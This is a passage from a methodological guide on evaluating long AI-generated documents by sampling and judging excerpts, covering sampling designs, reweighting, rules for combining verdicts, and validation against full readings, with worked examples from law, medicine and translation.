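The evaluator has to account for the grouping when she reports the result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a *clustered standard error*, which multiplies the deviations from the overall average for every two scores in the same group and adds these products to the usual calculation. If scores within a group tend to be similar, the margin of error grows. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found, in simulations with several texts per person, that correcting the effective sample size is not enough. The calculation must also use the right degrees of freedom,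 which for grouped data depend mainly on the number of groups, so fifteen pairs of documents remain a small sample even if they yield 150 answers.

### Judging half of a summary

*LongEval* also directly tested how closely scores based on part of a text match scores based on all of it. Krishna and colleagues used 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, some written by people and some by language models. The summaries averaged a little over 200 words. Three freelancers with relevant experience marked each clause as supported by the source or not, and a summary's score was the share of its clauses marked as supported. The researchers then kept a random 10% to 90% of each freelancer's marks and compared the resulting scores with those based on all the marks.

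Scores based on half the clauses had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full scores. Leaving ties aside, they put roughly nine out of ten pairs of summaries in the same order as the full scores. The spread between judges grew by 30–40%. Judges who marked every clause differed much less (a standard deviation of 7.8 points out of 100) than judges who rated whole summaries (14.0), so the spread could grow somewhat before partial marking lost this advantage. But on the biomedical summaries, marking 30% of the clauses or fewer left judges less consistent than rating the whole summary.

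This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the lawyer's task in three ways. The partial scores came from the same marks as the full ones, so a judge's mistake about a clause could appear in both and raise the correlation. The full score was also defined as an average over clauses, so the parts were bound to add up to the whole. And two drafts of similar quality are harder to rank than two summaries picked from a varied set.

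Judging half the clauses wouldn't halve the time, because the first few clauses took longest and nearly all of the five freelancers who answered a questionnaire said they had to read the entire source first. Krishna and colleagues also warn that partial marking may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, since the summaries they tested had many.

*Monocle* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has an LLM judge score each segment of a long text and then assess the whole, and uses the method's uncertainty to choose samples for people to annotate. This reduces how much people have to annotate, but it produces an unrepresentative sample, as does choosing clips on which reward predictors disagree.

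### Errors that a sample misses

A sample that estimates average quality well can still have little chance of catching a single critical error. Suppose a discharge summary has 40 sentences, one of which gives a dangerous dose, and a doctor reads six at random. She has a 6/40, or 15%, chance of seeing the error. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read 38 sentences.

If there are three such errors, the chance that all of them fall among the 34 sentences she doesn't read is

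(34/40) × (33/39) × (32/38) = 61%

so she sees at least one with a probability of 39%. She would need 25 sentences for a 95% chance. This calculation assumes that she draws sentences one by one. If all three errors are in the same paragraph and she samples whole paragraphs, they are no easier to find than one.

The doctor also has to recognise the mistake when she sees the sentence. If she recognises four out of five such mistakes, the 15% chance of seeing it becomes a 12% chance of catching it. The evaluator should also ask judges to flag critical errors separately, so that one isn't overlooked when an output wins most of its comparisons.

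The same problem arises when an evaluator wants to know how often a system makes critical errors. If 1% of passages contain one, she needs 299 independent passages to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, because 0.99^299 is just under 5%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives this figure for tests that try to provoke harmful answers from AI models. Kaur also calculates that a run of 520 tests without a failure is about 14 times as likely from a system that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. If the two rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, such a run is only 1.3 times as likely from the safer system, so it is almost no evidence of which system she has.

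Kaur's remedy is a test that better separates risky systems from acceptable ones. Suppose a risky system fails a test 90% of the time and an acceptable one fails it 10% of the time. Passing that test once is as informative as passing about 4,400 tests that the risky system fails one time in 1,000 and the acceptable one fails one time in 2,000. The rates are made up, but they suggest using a more targeted check on a discharge summary. A pharmacist who checks every dose against the patient's records is far more likely to find a dangerous one than a doctor who reads six random sentences.

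### Uniform, stratified and risk-weighted samples

In a *uniform* sample, every passage has the same chance of selection. This method is simple and hard to manipulate, but a small sample can easily over-represent or under-represent part of the document. The 20-page memorandum with fifteen pages of background and five of analysis contains 40 half-page passages, ten of them analysis. A uniform sample of ten passages has a 20% chance of including at most one passage of analysis.

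A *stratified* sample avoids this by fixing the number of passages from each section and drawing them at random within it. How many to take from each depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. If analysis accounts for 80% of a memorandum's value, and results vary about equally in both sections, a sample of ten passages estimates overall quality most precisely when eight come from the analysis and two from the background. Taking five from each gives the same precision as about 7.4 comparisons split in that 8:2 ratio, and taking two from the analysis and eight from the background gives the same precision as only about 3.1.

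Taking the same number of excerpts from each section makes sense when the evaluator wants to know about each section separately. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used this design to check its LLM judges, taking 15 items from each of nine models and spreading them across the judges' score levels. The paper notes that the resulting figures describe this balanced sample, not the judges' average agreement on the raw output.

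If an LLM judge has already scored everything, the evaluator can also group the passages by how much she trusts its scores. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) assigns more human reviews to groups where the LLM predicts human ratings less well. This saves the most human work when the LLM is much more reliable in some groups than in others. For a memorandum, it might mean leaving most questions of style to the LLM and having the lawyer review the legal analysis.

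A *risk-weighted* sample is more likely to include passages where a mistake would do more harm or is more likely. If ten of the 40 sentences in the discharge summary contain doses or instructions, and the doctor still reads six, each of those ten has a higher chance of being selected than each of the other 30.

| Sentences read | Chance of seeing an error in a dose or instruction | Chance of seeing an error elsewhere |
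|---|---|---|
| Six of all 40 | 15% | 15% |
| Four of the risky ten and two of the other 30 | 40% | 7% |
| Six of the risky ten and none of the rest | 60% | 0% |

If a critical error has an 80% chance of being in a sentence that gives a dose or instruction, reading four of these risky sentences and two others finds it 33% of the time, more than twice as often as reading six sentences chosen uniformly at random. If risky sentences are no more likely than the rest to contain the error, both methods find it 15% of the time. The mixed sample does worse only if risky sentences are less likely than the rest to contain the error. Reading six risky sentences would find the error 48% of the time in the first case, but the evaluator could never discover that she was wrong about which sentences are risky.

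For short documents, it is often better to read every risky passage and sample only the rest. A doctor comparing two summaries can read all ten sentences about doses and instructions in both, then compare a random sample of the other sentences. A lawyer can do the same with deadlines, cited cases and final recommendations.

### Reweighting the results

Once some passages have a higher chance of selection than others, a plain count of wins no longer describes the document. To correct for this, the evaluator weights each result:

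weight = importance of the passage / chance that the sample included it

Suppose the lawyer compares five pairs of background passages and five pairs of analysis passages. Draft A wins four of the background comparisons and draft B wins four of the analysis comparisons, so the drafts tie if every comparison counts equally.

If every page matters equally, each of the 40 passages has an importance of 1. A background passage had a 5/30 chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 6. A passage of analysis had a 5/10 chance, so it gets a weight of 2. A's wins add up to 4 × 6 + 1 × 2 = 26 out of a total weight of 40, so A leads with 65% of the weight.

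If analysis accounts for 80% of the value, each of its ten passages has an importance of 0.08, and each of the 30 background passages has an importance of 0.2/30, or about 0.0067. The weights become 0.16 and 0.04. A's share falls to 4 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.16 = 0.32, so B leads with 68%. Because the same ten answers can put either draft ahead, depending on the weights, the lawyer should decide how much each section matters before she sees any results.

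Reweighting also corrects estimates of how many errors a document contains. If the doctor reads four of the ten risky sentences and two of the other 30, each risky sentence read counts as 2.5 sentences and each ordinary one as 15. One error among the risky sentences then gives an estimate of about 2.5 errors in the whole summary. Without the weights, one error in six sentences would give an estimate of almost seven in 40. But one error in an ordinary sentence would add 15 to the weighted estimate, so very unequal weights make it unstable. Reweighting also cannot correct for passages that had no chance of being selected.

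### Who chooses the excerpts

Neither the AI system nor its developer should choose the excerpts. If draft B loses 28 of the 40 possible comparisons, its developer can still show ten wins in a row by picking from the twelve it wins, even if every judge answers honestly and correctly. A system that chooses "representative" passages from its own work could produce the same result without anyone intending it. And if a developer knows that judges always see the introduction and conclusion, training may improve those sections and neglect the rest.

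An outside program can also select the wrong passages. Krishna and colleagues tested software that highlights the parts of a source relevant to each clause of a summary. The best program placed the right sentence among its first three suggestions only 61% of the time. Judges were about as accurate with the highlights (92%) as without them (93%), but the researchers still advised reading the whole source because relying on the highlights could bias judges. Those judges could also search the full source, whereas a lawyer who sees only the selected passages has less chance to notice a bad selection.

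The evaluator should write down the sampling rule first, wait until both drafts are final, and then draw the passages with a random number generator. With aligned excerpts, she can draw from the list of jobs the document has to do, so neither draft's layout affects the selection. If she replaces a passage because it is hard to judge, she should record that too. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), which includes a manual review of 284 papers on long-form text generation, found that researchers often leave out important details of how they designed their human evaluations.

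She should also fix the number of comparisons in advance. Suppose two drafts are equally good, so each comparison is a coin toss, and someone who favours draft A checks the count after every answer. If he can stop as soon as A is ahead, he will get the result he wants within nine comparisons about 75% of the time.

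## Combining the excerpt judgments into a verdict

The lawyer has compared ten pairs of excerpts and needs a rule that turns her answers into a choice between the two memoranda. Reasonable rules can produce different verdicts from the same answers, so she should choose the rule, like the weights, before she sees the results.

### Counting wins

The simplest rule is to pick the draft that won more excerpts. This assumes that the excerpts represent the document, that they all matter equally, and that the winning margins are similar in size. The last assumption fails in the example of seven small wins and three large losses, and the same thing happens with real data.

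Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, ranked AI systems by their average scores and by their Bradley-Terry scores, and compared the two rankings. In one test, nine models rated comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model whose rating was closer to the correct label (0 or 1) won the comparison. XGBoost had the highest Bradley-Terry score, although it was the least accurate, at 75% compared with 90% for the best model. XGBoost answered only 0 or 1, so when it was right, it narrowly beat every model that had answered 0.97. Its wrong answers were as wrong as possible, but it lost no more comparisons than it would have with a small error. The accuracy figures are approximate because the "correct" labels were the majority vote of the nine models.

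Levtsov and Ustalov then rounded every rating to 0 or 1. The correlation between the Bradley-Terry ranking and accuracy rose from −0.23 to 0.93, but 88% of the comparisons became ties. They counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which pushed the scores together. The nine models scored between 0.089 and 0.122, and equal models would each have scored 0.111. Establishing such small gaps takes many comparisons. Ties did less harm in a test on generated text, where the pairwise ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by average score when half the comparisons were artificial ties.

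With only two drafts, how ties are counted can't change the winner, but it changes how convincing the win looks. If A wins four comparisons, loses one and ties five, counting each tie as half a win gives A 65% of the total. Leaving out the ties gives it 80%. The lower figure better reflects how close the drafts are.

### An effect for each document

For one pair of drafts, the Bradley-Terry formula only converts the share of wins into a score difference, so it gives the same winner as counting. It is more useful when an evaluator has comparisons from many pairs of documents by the same two systems. She can then separate how good the systems are from how well each happened to do on a particular task:

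ln(odds that A's excerpt wins on task *t*) = s + uₜ

Here *s* is system A's overall lead, and uₜ is the *document effect*, which is how much A's lead on the pair of documents for task *t* differs from *s*. The document effects average zero, and the evaluator estimates their spread from the data.

Pooling excerpts across tasks can make a lead look more certain than it is. Suppose A wins nine of ten excerpts on one task, nine of ten on another and three of ten on a third. Pooling them gives 21 wins out of 30, or log odds of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.40. That lead is more than two standard errors, which usually counts as good evidence. Calculated separately, the log odds for the three tasks are 2.20, 2.20 and −0.85, which average 1.18 with a standard error of 1.02. This method allows for differences between tasks and puts A's lead at only 1.2 standard errors, so the evaluator needs more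 tasks.

The same model can help the lawyer with her own pair if she has earlier comparisons of the two systems. Suppose B wins seven of her ten excerpts, so the log odds are −0.85 from A's side, with a variance of 1/3 + 1/7, or 0.48. On earlier tasks A led by 0.5 on average, and the document effects had a variance of 0.5. Weighting each figure by one over its variance gives

(−0.85/0.48 + 0.5/0.5) / (1/0.48 + 1/0.5) ≈ −0.19

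B is still ahead, but the probability that its excerpts really are better more often than A's drops from about 89% to 65%. This assumes that the new case resembles the earlier ones. A lawyer with an unusual case should give the earlier results less weight.

### Adding up weighted leads

A weighted sum takes account of how far ahead each draft is in each section and how much that section matters:

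verdict = w₁ × lead₁ + w₂ × lead₂ + …

This rule assumes that quality is additive across sections. It also needs the size of each lead, which can't be measured from a single judge's choice. If several lawyers compare the same sections, the evaluator can use the log odds of their votes. Suppose four out of five prefer B's analysis and three out of five prefer A's background. B then leads by ln(4/1) = 1.39 on analysis, and A leads by ln(3/2) = 0.41 on background. If analysis accounts for 80% of the memorandum's value and background for 20%, B is ahead overall by 0.8 × 1.39 − 0.2 × 0.41 = 1.03. A unanimous vote would make the lead infinite, so evaluators commonly add half a vote to each side.

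Log odds measure how reliably judges prefer one passage, not how much the difference matters. Five lawyers will all notice that a draft misspells the client's name, but they may split three to two over a subtle mistake that loses the case. If the evaluator expects differences like these, she should ask the lawyers directly how much each would matter to the client.

### Why excerpts can't show whether longer is better

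When drafts differ in length, subtracting the same amount from every excerpt's score can change which draft has the higher total, and better judges can't solve this problem. Suppose draft A has ten excerpts with an average score of 0.5, and draft B has sixteen of the same length with an average of 0.4. The totals are 5.0 and 6.4, so B wins. If the evaluator subtracts 0.3 from every excerpt's score, the averages become 0.2 and 0.1, the totals become 2.0 and 1.6, and A wins.

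Comparisons of equal-length excerpts can't show which set of scores is right, because with either set, an excerpt with A's average score beats one with B's 52.5% of the time. Similarly, comparisons of clips couldn't show whether an agent should hurry towards its goal.

The constant matters because it decides which passages are worth including. A passage should score zero if the document would be just as good without it. Subtracting 0.3 amounts to saying that a passage with an original score of 0.3 adds nothing. The two drafts tie when the constant *c* satisfies

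10 × (0.5 − c) = 16 × (0.4 − c)

which gives *c* = 0.23. If passages are worth including only when they score above 0.23, A is better. If weaker passages are also worth having, B is.

### Sum, average or a judged value for coverage

Adding up the excerpt scores is a common default. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, defines the total reward for an output as the sum of the rewards for its segments. But if an ordinary passage scores above zero, a writer can raise the total by pasting in more background.

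Averaging avoids the problem of the constant, since A's average is 0.1 higher whatever the evaluator subtracts. But the average doesn't measure how much the memorandum covers. If A's writer adds an accurate paragraph on the time limit that scores 0.4, the average falls from 0.50 to 0.49, although the client is probably better off. Cutting the memorandum to its best paragraph would raise the average.

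A better approach is to ask someone what the extra coverage is worth. Suppose ten of B's sixteen excerpts cover the same points as A's ten, and the other six cover points that A leaves out. If B's excerpts average 0.4 in both groups, A leads by an average of 0.1 on each shared point, or 1.0 in total. B is better only if its six extra excerpts add more than that. The evaluator can ask the lawyer, "Would the client gain more from A's better treatment of these ten points or from B's six extra excerpts?" Her answer shows whether the constant is above or below 0.23.

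To answer well, the lawyer has to read the extra passages and an outline of both drafts. That takes longer than comparing another pair of excerpts, but she would learn nothing about coverage from another pair.

### Scorers trained on excerpts

Researchers face the same choice when they train a scorer on short excerpts and then apply it to longer documents. An early example is *QuRating* (Wettig, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for selecting training data for language models. GPT-3.5 compared 250,000 pairs of snippets on each of four qualities, such as writing style and educational value. Each snippet had at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or somewhat under 400 words. A smaller model then learned from these comparisons, using the Bradley-Terry formula, to score individual texts on each quality. It predicted over 93% of GPT-3.5's choices on pairs it had not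 seen.

Wettig and colleagues' scorer was trained only on short snippets, so they split longer texts into segments of up to 512 tokens and averaged the scores, giving longer segments more weight. However, the "documents" in their collection were 1,024-token sequences, so a typical text had only two segments. The method's success in selecting training data is therefore weak evidence about how to combine forty passages of a memorandum.

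*Edu-QuRating* (Garrod, Ince and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to educational texts, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. Their best scorer predicted an average of 91.7% of the judge's choices between excerpts across six qualities. They then scored 322 million web documents by cutting each into 512-token chunks and averaging the chunk scores. They don't mention weighting the chunks by length. In an unweighted average, the last 20 tokens of a 532-token document would count as much as the first 512.

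The accuracy tests in both papers used pairs of excerpts, so they don't show that the averages rank whole documents correctly. Garrod and colleagues found that small language models trained on texts the researchers selected did slightly better on nine benchmarks (the main version of their filter scored 39.0%, against 38.1%), but each figure comes from a single training run. An average also suits selecting training data better than it suits the lawyer's purpose. Someone with a fixed number of training tokens wants the most value per token, and other documents can cover whatever one leaves out, but the lawyer's client will read only one memorandum.

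### Learning the scores of parts from judgments of the whole

An evaluator can instead collect preferences between whole outputs and use them to learn the value of each part. People routinely collect such preferences when they train language models, while preferences between parts are hard to obtain.

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train language models in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*. They started a new segment wherever a language model was unsure of the next token, which produced phrases of up to about twenty tokens. A scorer rated each segment, and the average rating became the score of the whole response. They trained the scorer so that these averages predicted which response people had preferred. They chose the average because the preferred responses seemed better on average in examples from their data, and they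 say that other tasks may need a different rule.

When Yin and colleagues used the scorer to train a language model, though, they trained it to maximise the sum of the segment scores. Adding 0.3 to every segment score raises both responses' averages by 0.3, so a scorer trained by comparing averages can't learn whether such a constant should be there. The constant does affect a sum, because it is added once for each segment. Yin and colleagues dealt with this indirectly. They subtracted the typical score for a segment at that point in a response, so that only better-than-typical segments added to the total, and divided by the typical spread. This raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that adjusts for response length, from 19.6% to 31.1%. Subtracting one overall average and dividing by one overall spread gave only 17.3%, so removing a constant can't explain the improvement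 by itself.

The trained model reached 31.1% with the segment scorer and 27.1% with a scorer for whole responses. But when Yin and colleagues used the whole-response scorer on segments, the result fell to 14.4%, below the model's 18.9% before training. Evidently, a scorer that works well on complete responses can still score segments poorly.

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, found the same weakness when they used a whole-response scorer on sentences. Their own method scores a sentence by how much the response's running score changes when the sentence is added. If every sentence has equal weight, these changes add up to the final score minus the starting score, and the scorer is no different from one that reads the whole response at once. Qiu and colleagues therefore trained the scorer to learn a weight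 for each sentence. The weighted version was 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a whole-response scorer on RewardBench, a test of how well scorers predict preferences. A version that averaged the running scores did worse than the whole-response scorer.

Preferences between whole outputs can reveal the constant if the outputs differ in length and the evaluator adds up the scores. Suppose judges keep choosing longer memos even though their passages are slightly worse than those in shorter ones. The sums can predict those choices only if an ordinary passage scores well above zero. But judges may choose long documents because they look thorough, and the scores would reflect that preference too.

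Qiu and colleagues trained on preferences for about 64,000 prompts, far more than any law firm will have. But if lawyers have read fifty pairs of memoranda in full, an evaluator can fit a much smaller model to predict which memorandum they chose. The model would use three differences between the drafts: the quality of the background section, the quality of the analysis, and length. Each difference gets a weight, and three weights are about as many as fifty choices can support. The weight on length would show whether these lawyers prefer longer memoranda when the sections are equally good.

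### Letting one error decide

Any rule that counts wins limits the damage a single passage can do. Levtsov and Ustalov tested this with six sources of rewritten text, including AI systems. They added long random strings to a random 5% of each source's outputs, then ranked the spoiled versions alongside the originals. The spoiled version of a system called MICE ranked below all six originals on the average number of edits needed to reach the correct text, but above three of them on Bradley-Terry scores. Spoiling 5% of a system's outputs can change at most 5% of its comparisons, however bad those outputs are.

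Levtsov and Ustalov conclude that average scores can underestimate a strong system that makes rare but serious errors. They recommend using more than one measure, since pairwise comparisons tend to miss rare but large failures. The average may underestimate a system if someone will notice and discard its occasional garbled output. But if 5% of a hospital's discharge summaries contain a dangerous dose, the average should fall sharply, and the pairwise ranking overrates the system.

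A veto rejects any draft in which a judge finds a critical error, however many comparisons the draft wins. Some evaluations with physicians go further and count any error against the whole output. A veto makes sense only if nothing else in the draft can make up for the error, which isn't always true. If the lawyer can replace an overruled case in five minutes and the rest of the argument still holds, the error shouldn't decide between two drafts that she will edit anyway.

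The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of excerpts. If a judge wrongly reports a critical error in 5% of sound excerpts, a sound draft has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten excerpts and a 64% chance in twenty. Requiring a second, independent judge to confirm each report cuts the risk over ten excerpts to about 2.5%. However, if each judge recognises 80% of real errors, both will recognise only 64%. It is better for the second judge to check the reported error against the source than to judge the excerpt afresh. The evaluator should also search both drafts equally hard, because a draft that judges read more closely is more likely to be rejected.

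Garrod and colleagues used a related rule to select web documents, keeping only those that scored above the median on all three of factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, so a document couldn't make up for poor accuracy by being engaging. The filter kept 16% of the documents. It would have kept 12.5% if the three scores were unrelated. But each document's accuracy score was an average over its chunks. If nine chunks score 1 and one scores −4, the average is 0.5, which could easily pass. To catch a single bad chunk, the evaluator has to apply the threshold to each chunk before averaging.

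### Reading the whole once for global qualities

The remaining approach is to judge excerpts only on the qualities visible in them, then have someone check the whole document once for completeness, consistency and structure. Monocle, Wang and colleagues' method for LLM judges, works this way. One judge scores each chunk of a long text from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including coverage and logic, and explains each score. A second judge receives all the chunks with their scores and explanations, and scores the whole text on the same qualities.

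They tested the method on 92 academic papers written by language models, where each chunk was one or more sections. Fifteen students scored the papers. At least two students rated each paper, and each rating took about an hour. The table shows how well GPT-4o mini's scores correlated with the students' scores, with and without examples that people had already scored.

| How the model judged | Without scored examples | With scored examples |
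|---|---|---|
| The whole paper at once | 0.228 | 0.205 |
| Each chunk, then the whole | 0.351 | 0.550 |

Judging the chunks first seems to help, and examples helped only when the model judged the chunks first. Examples for the chunk judge alone brought the correlation to 0.479, and examples for the second judge added the rest of the gain. Randomly chosen examples gave a correlation of 0.389, compared with 0.550 for examples on which the model's repeated scores varied most. The best result was 0.568, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

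With only 92 papers, each of these correlations could be off by nearly 0.2, so the gap between 0.228 and 0.351 may be partly due to chance. Wang and colleagues also didn't test a version that averages the chunk scores without a second judge, so their results can't show how much judging the whole text adds. The method doesn't save any reading either, because the second judge gets the full text.

A training experiment by Garrod and colleagues gives some indirect evidence that a separate check is useful. They rewarded a small language model for writing teaching materials that their scorers rated highly. An LLM judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's 78% of the time for teaching quality, but only 41% of the time for following instructions. When they added a reward for matching a good response's length, format and attention to instructions, the figures rose to 81%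 and 68%. The test had only 73 prompts and doesn't establish why instruction-following fell, but the first reward didn't check whether a response did what the teacher asked.

A human judge's look at the whole output must be much shorter than a full reading, or the excerpts save no time. The lawyer could spend ten minutes on each memorandum, reading the opening, the headings and the recommendations, and checking it against the list of jobs it has to do. She should do this before she learns which draft won more excerpts, so that the count doesn't influence her. Leaving clarity and style out of this judgment would also help, since the excerpts have already covered them.

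If the excerpts favour A and her look at the whole output favours B, she should already have decided which judgment matters more to this client. A client who must act next week may need complete advice more than clear prose. If she can't say which matters more, she should use her remaining time to read the sections where the two judgments conflict.

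## Testing excerpt verdicts against judgments of the whole

Even if the lawyer follows all the advice so far, the method may still pick the wrong memorandum. An evaluator can test it by having experts read some pairs of documents in full and counting how often their choices match the excerpt verdicts. The test has to use earlier documents of the same kind, because reading the lawyer's own two drafts in full would make the excerpts pointless.

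### Running the test

The evaluator first settles the sampling rule, the section weights and the rule for combining answers. She then takes these steps:

1. Draw pairs of documents at random from the kind she wants to judge this way.
2. Have one group of experts compare excerpts, and work out the verdict for each pair.
3. Have a separate group compare the same documents in full, without knowing the verdicts. Two experts should read at least some of the pairs independently.
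4. Count how often the verdicts match the full readings, and check whether both rank the AI systems in the same order.
5. Examine the pairs on which they differ.

Different lawyers should judge the excerpts and the full documents. A lawyer who does both will remember the excerpts and apply the same tastes to the full documents, which makes the two methods look more alike than they are. Those reading the full documents should make one overall choice before explaining it. If they instead score each section and the evaluator adds up the scores, the test only compares one set of judgments about parts with another.

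A match rate means little without a baseline. In the study by Xu and colleagues, picking the longer answer matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, so excerpt verdicts that matched 70% of those choices would hardly be worth the effort. The evaluator should test simple rules like this on her own pairs. She should also split the results by how decisive the verdicts were. If nine-to-one verdicts match the full readings 90% of the time and six-to-four verdicts match 55% of the time, the lawyer can stop after a nine-to-one verdict but should read more after a six-to-four one.

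The test takes many hours of reading. At three minutes per pair of half-pages, comparing two 20-page drafts in full takes two hours, so 100 pairs with two readers each take 400 hours. Judging by excerpts saves an hour and a half per comparison, so it takes about 270 comparisons to recover the time spent on the test, and a firm that compares only two memoranda a month would do better to read both in full.

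### Documents and systems

Agreement on individual documents and agreement on systems can come apart. Suppose full readers prefer system A's document in 60 of 100 pairs, and the excerpt verdicts match them in 74. The 26 mismatches could fall in different ways:

| | Readers chose A, excerpts chose B | Readers chose B, excerpts chose A | Excerpt verdicts for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced mismatches | 13 | 13 | 60 |
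| Lopsided mismatches | 23 | 3 | 40 |

The match rate is the same in both rows, but in the second row the excerpt verdicts put the wrong system ahead. If you tossed a fair coin 26 times, you would get a split at least as uneven as 23 to 3 less than once in 10,000 tries, so a bias this large is easy to spot.

A method can also appear to rank systems well while judging individual documents poorly. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which checked a benchmark for long research answers against expert preferences, warns that strong agreement about systems doesn't guarantee agreement about individual reports. Leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the system-level correlation markedly, to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the reports where experts agreed. A correlation that changes this much when one system is removed is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

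### Learning from the mismatches

When the excerpt verdict differs from the judgment of the whole, a third expert can review both documents, the excerpts and everyone's reasons to decide what went wrong. If the sample missed the decisive passage, the evaluator may need more excerpts or a sample weighted towards risky sections. If one draft left something out, the evaluator needs a checklist. The expert may also find that the excerpt verdict was right and that a polished conclusion swayed the person who read the full documents.

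For a few of these pairs, it helps to have the first group compare every excerpt. If the verdict still differs from the full reading, a larger sample won't fix the problem. The third expert should check some of the matching pairs too, because both methods can pick the wrong draft. If the evaluator changes the weights after seeing the mismatches, she needs fresh pairs to test the new weights.

### Allowing for readers who make mistakes

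Full readers also get things wrong, so some mismatches are their fault. If two readers judge the same pairs, their agreement gives an estimate of how often. Suppose each is right with probability *r*, their mistakes are independent, and they are equally likely to err whichever draft is better. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement between readers = r² + (1 − r)²

If they agree 82% of the time, then

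r = (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9

so each reader is right 90% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 0.1, which assumes that both readers are nearly always wrong.) Now let *v* be the probability that the excerpt verdict is right. It matches a reader when both are right or both are wrong:

match rate = v × r + (1 − v) × (1 − r)

If the verdict matches one reader 74% of the time, then 0.74 = 0.9*v* + 0.1(1 − *v*), so *v*, the verdict's accuracy, is about 80%. The readers' mistakes made the verdict look six points less accurate than it is. Even a perfect verdict would match one of these readers only 90% of the time.

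Expert agreement on long reports can be well below 82%. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts from a pool of 16 judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which by the formula means each was right about 83% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was highest for law and regulation, at 0.50, and lowest for the arts, at 0.35. If the experts' mistakes are independent, a method that always gave the correct verdict would match a single expert about 83% of the time, so a method can exceed the 71.4% that the paper treats as a practical upper limit for a model trained on these judgments.

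Using the majority of three readers removes much of the noise. If each reader is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97% of the time, and a verdict with 80% accuracy matches the majority 78% of the time, compared with 74% for a single reader. *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of generated speech, shows a similar effect. Its automated judge agreed with individual listeners 65% to 73% of the time, depending on which quality they judged, and with the most common answer 66% to 82% of the time. Some of that gain may come from dropping the cases where no answer got two votes, which were probably the hardest.

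The evaluator shouldn't apply the same correction to the excerpt judges. Their judgments are noisy too, but that noise will affect the lawyer's results whenever she uses the method, so the accuracy figure should include it. In *FrankenReport* (2026), for example, raters of different drafts of report sections reached a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.43.

### What breaks the correction

The estimate of 80% is too high if the excerpt judges and the full readers make the same mistakes. Suppose that in 10% of pairs everyone prefers the worse draft because its prose is better. Full readers could then agree with each other 82% of the time, and excerpt verdicts could match theirs 74% of the time, even if the excerpt verdicts were right only 70% of the time. This seems the most likely failure with AI drafts, since fluent writing can mislead someone who reads twenty pages as easily as someone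 who reads half a page.

The estimate is too low if the full readers share mistakes that the excerpt judges avoid. For example, the full readers might both favor longer documents, which *JudgmentBench* had to test separately because its better documents were also longer. Suppose two readers are each right 80% of the time but agree on 82% of pairs. A verdict that matches each reader 74% of the time is then right 90% of the time, provided its mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

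Differences in difficulty have a smaller effect. If readers never err on the easier half of the pairs, and the excerpt verdict matches their judgments on 90% of that half and 58% of the harder half, the verdict's accuracy is 78% instead of 80%.

The formula has a deeper problem when readers disagree because they want different things. If one lawyer values caution and another values a clear answer, neither is making a mistake, so the formula corrects for errors that nobody made. The evaluator should therefore always report the uncorrected figures as well, as in "It agrees with a lawyer 74% of the time, and another lawyer would agree 82% of the time." Those figures are true whatever the reason for the disagreement.

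The correction also widens the margin of error. With 100 pairs, the match rate of 74% could be off by about 9 points either way, and the corrected 80% by about 11. To check the assumptions, the evaluator can include some pairs in which she has planted a flaw, for instance by replacing a good authority with an overruled case, so that she knows the answer. The readers' success rate on these pairs directly measures their accuracy, at least for flaws of that kind.

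### Sentences and documents in translation

Machine translation researchers have compared judgments of parts and wholes for years. The best-known study, *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018), responded to a claim that a machine translated Chinese news into English as well as professionals did. That claim rested on ratings of single sentences. In the study, professional translators chose between the human and machine versions, sometimes for isolated sentences and sometimes for whole articles of about eight sentences. Four translators judged accuracy of meaning against the Chinese text, and four judged the English alone.

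| What the translators judged | Machine better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Meaning, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| English, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| English, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged meaning, the machine's lead on single sentences was small enough to be chance, while the human version's lead on whole articles was statistically significant. Counting sentence wins would not have predicted the whole-article result. The human version won 46% of the sentence choices, excluding ties, so a majority vote over eight such sentences would, if anything, have favoured the machine. Läubli and colleagues found errors that only a reader of the whole article could see. In one six-sentence article, the machine gave the same app three names: "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move".

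The sentence result for meaning rests on only two translators, because Läubli and colleagues excluded the two who had already seen the articles. The remaining two still shifted toward the human version, preferring it in 46% of sentences and 58% of articles. Agreement between translators was low (0.13 to 0.32 after correction for chance), though they seem to have read with care, since they missed only one of 40 articles and five of 128 sentences in which Läubli and colleagues had deliberately scrambled one version. The sentences and articles were mostly different texts, so the study shows a shift in overall preference but can't show how often sentence choices predict the choice for a particular article.

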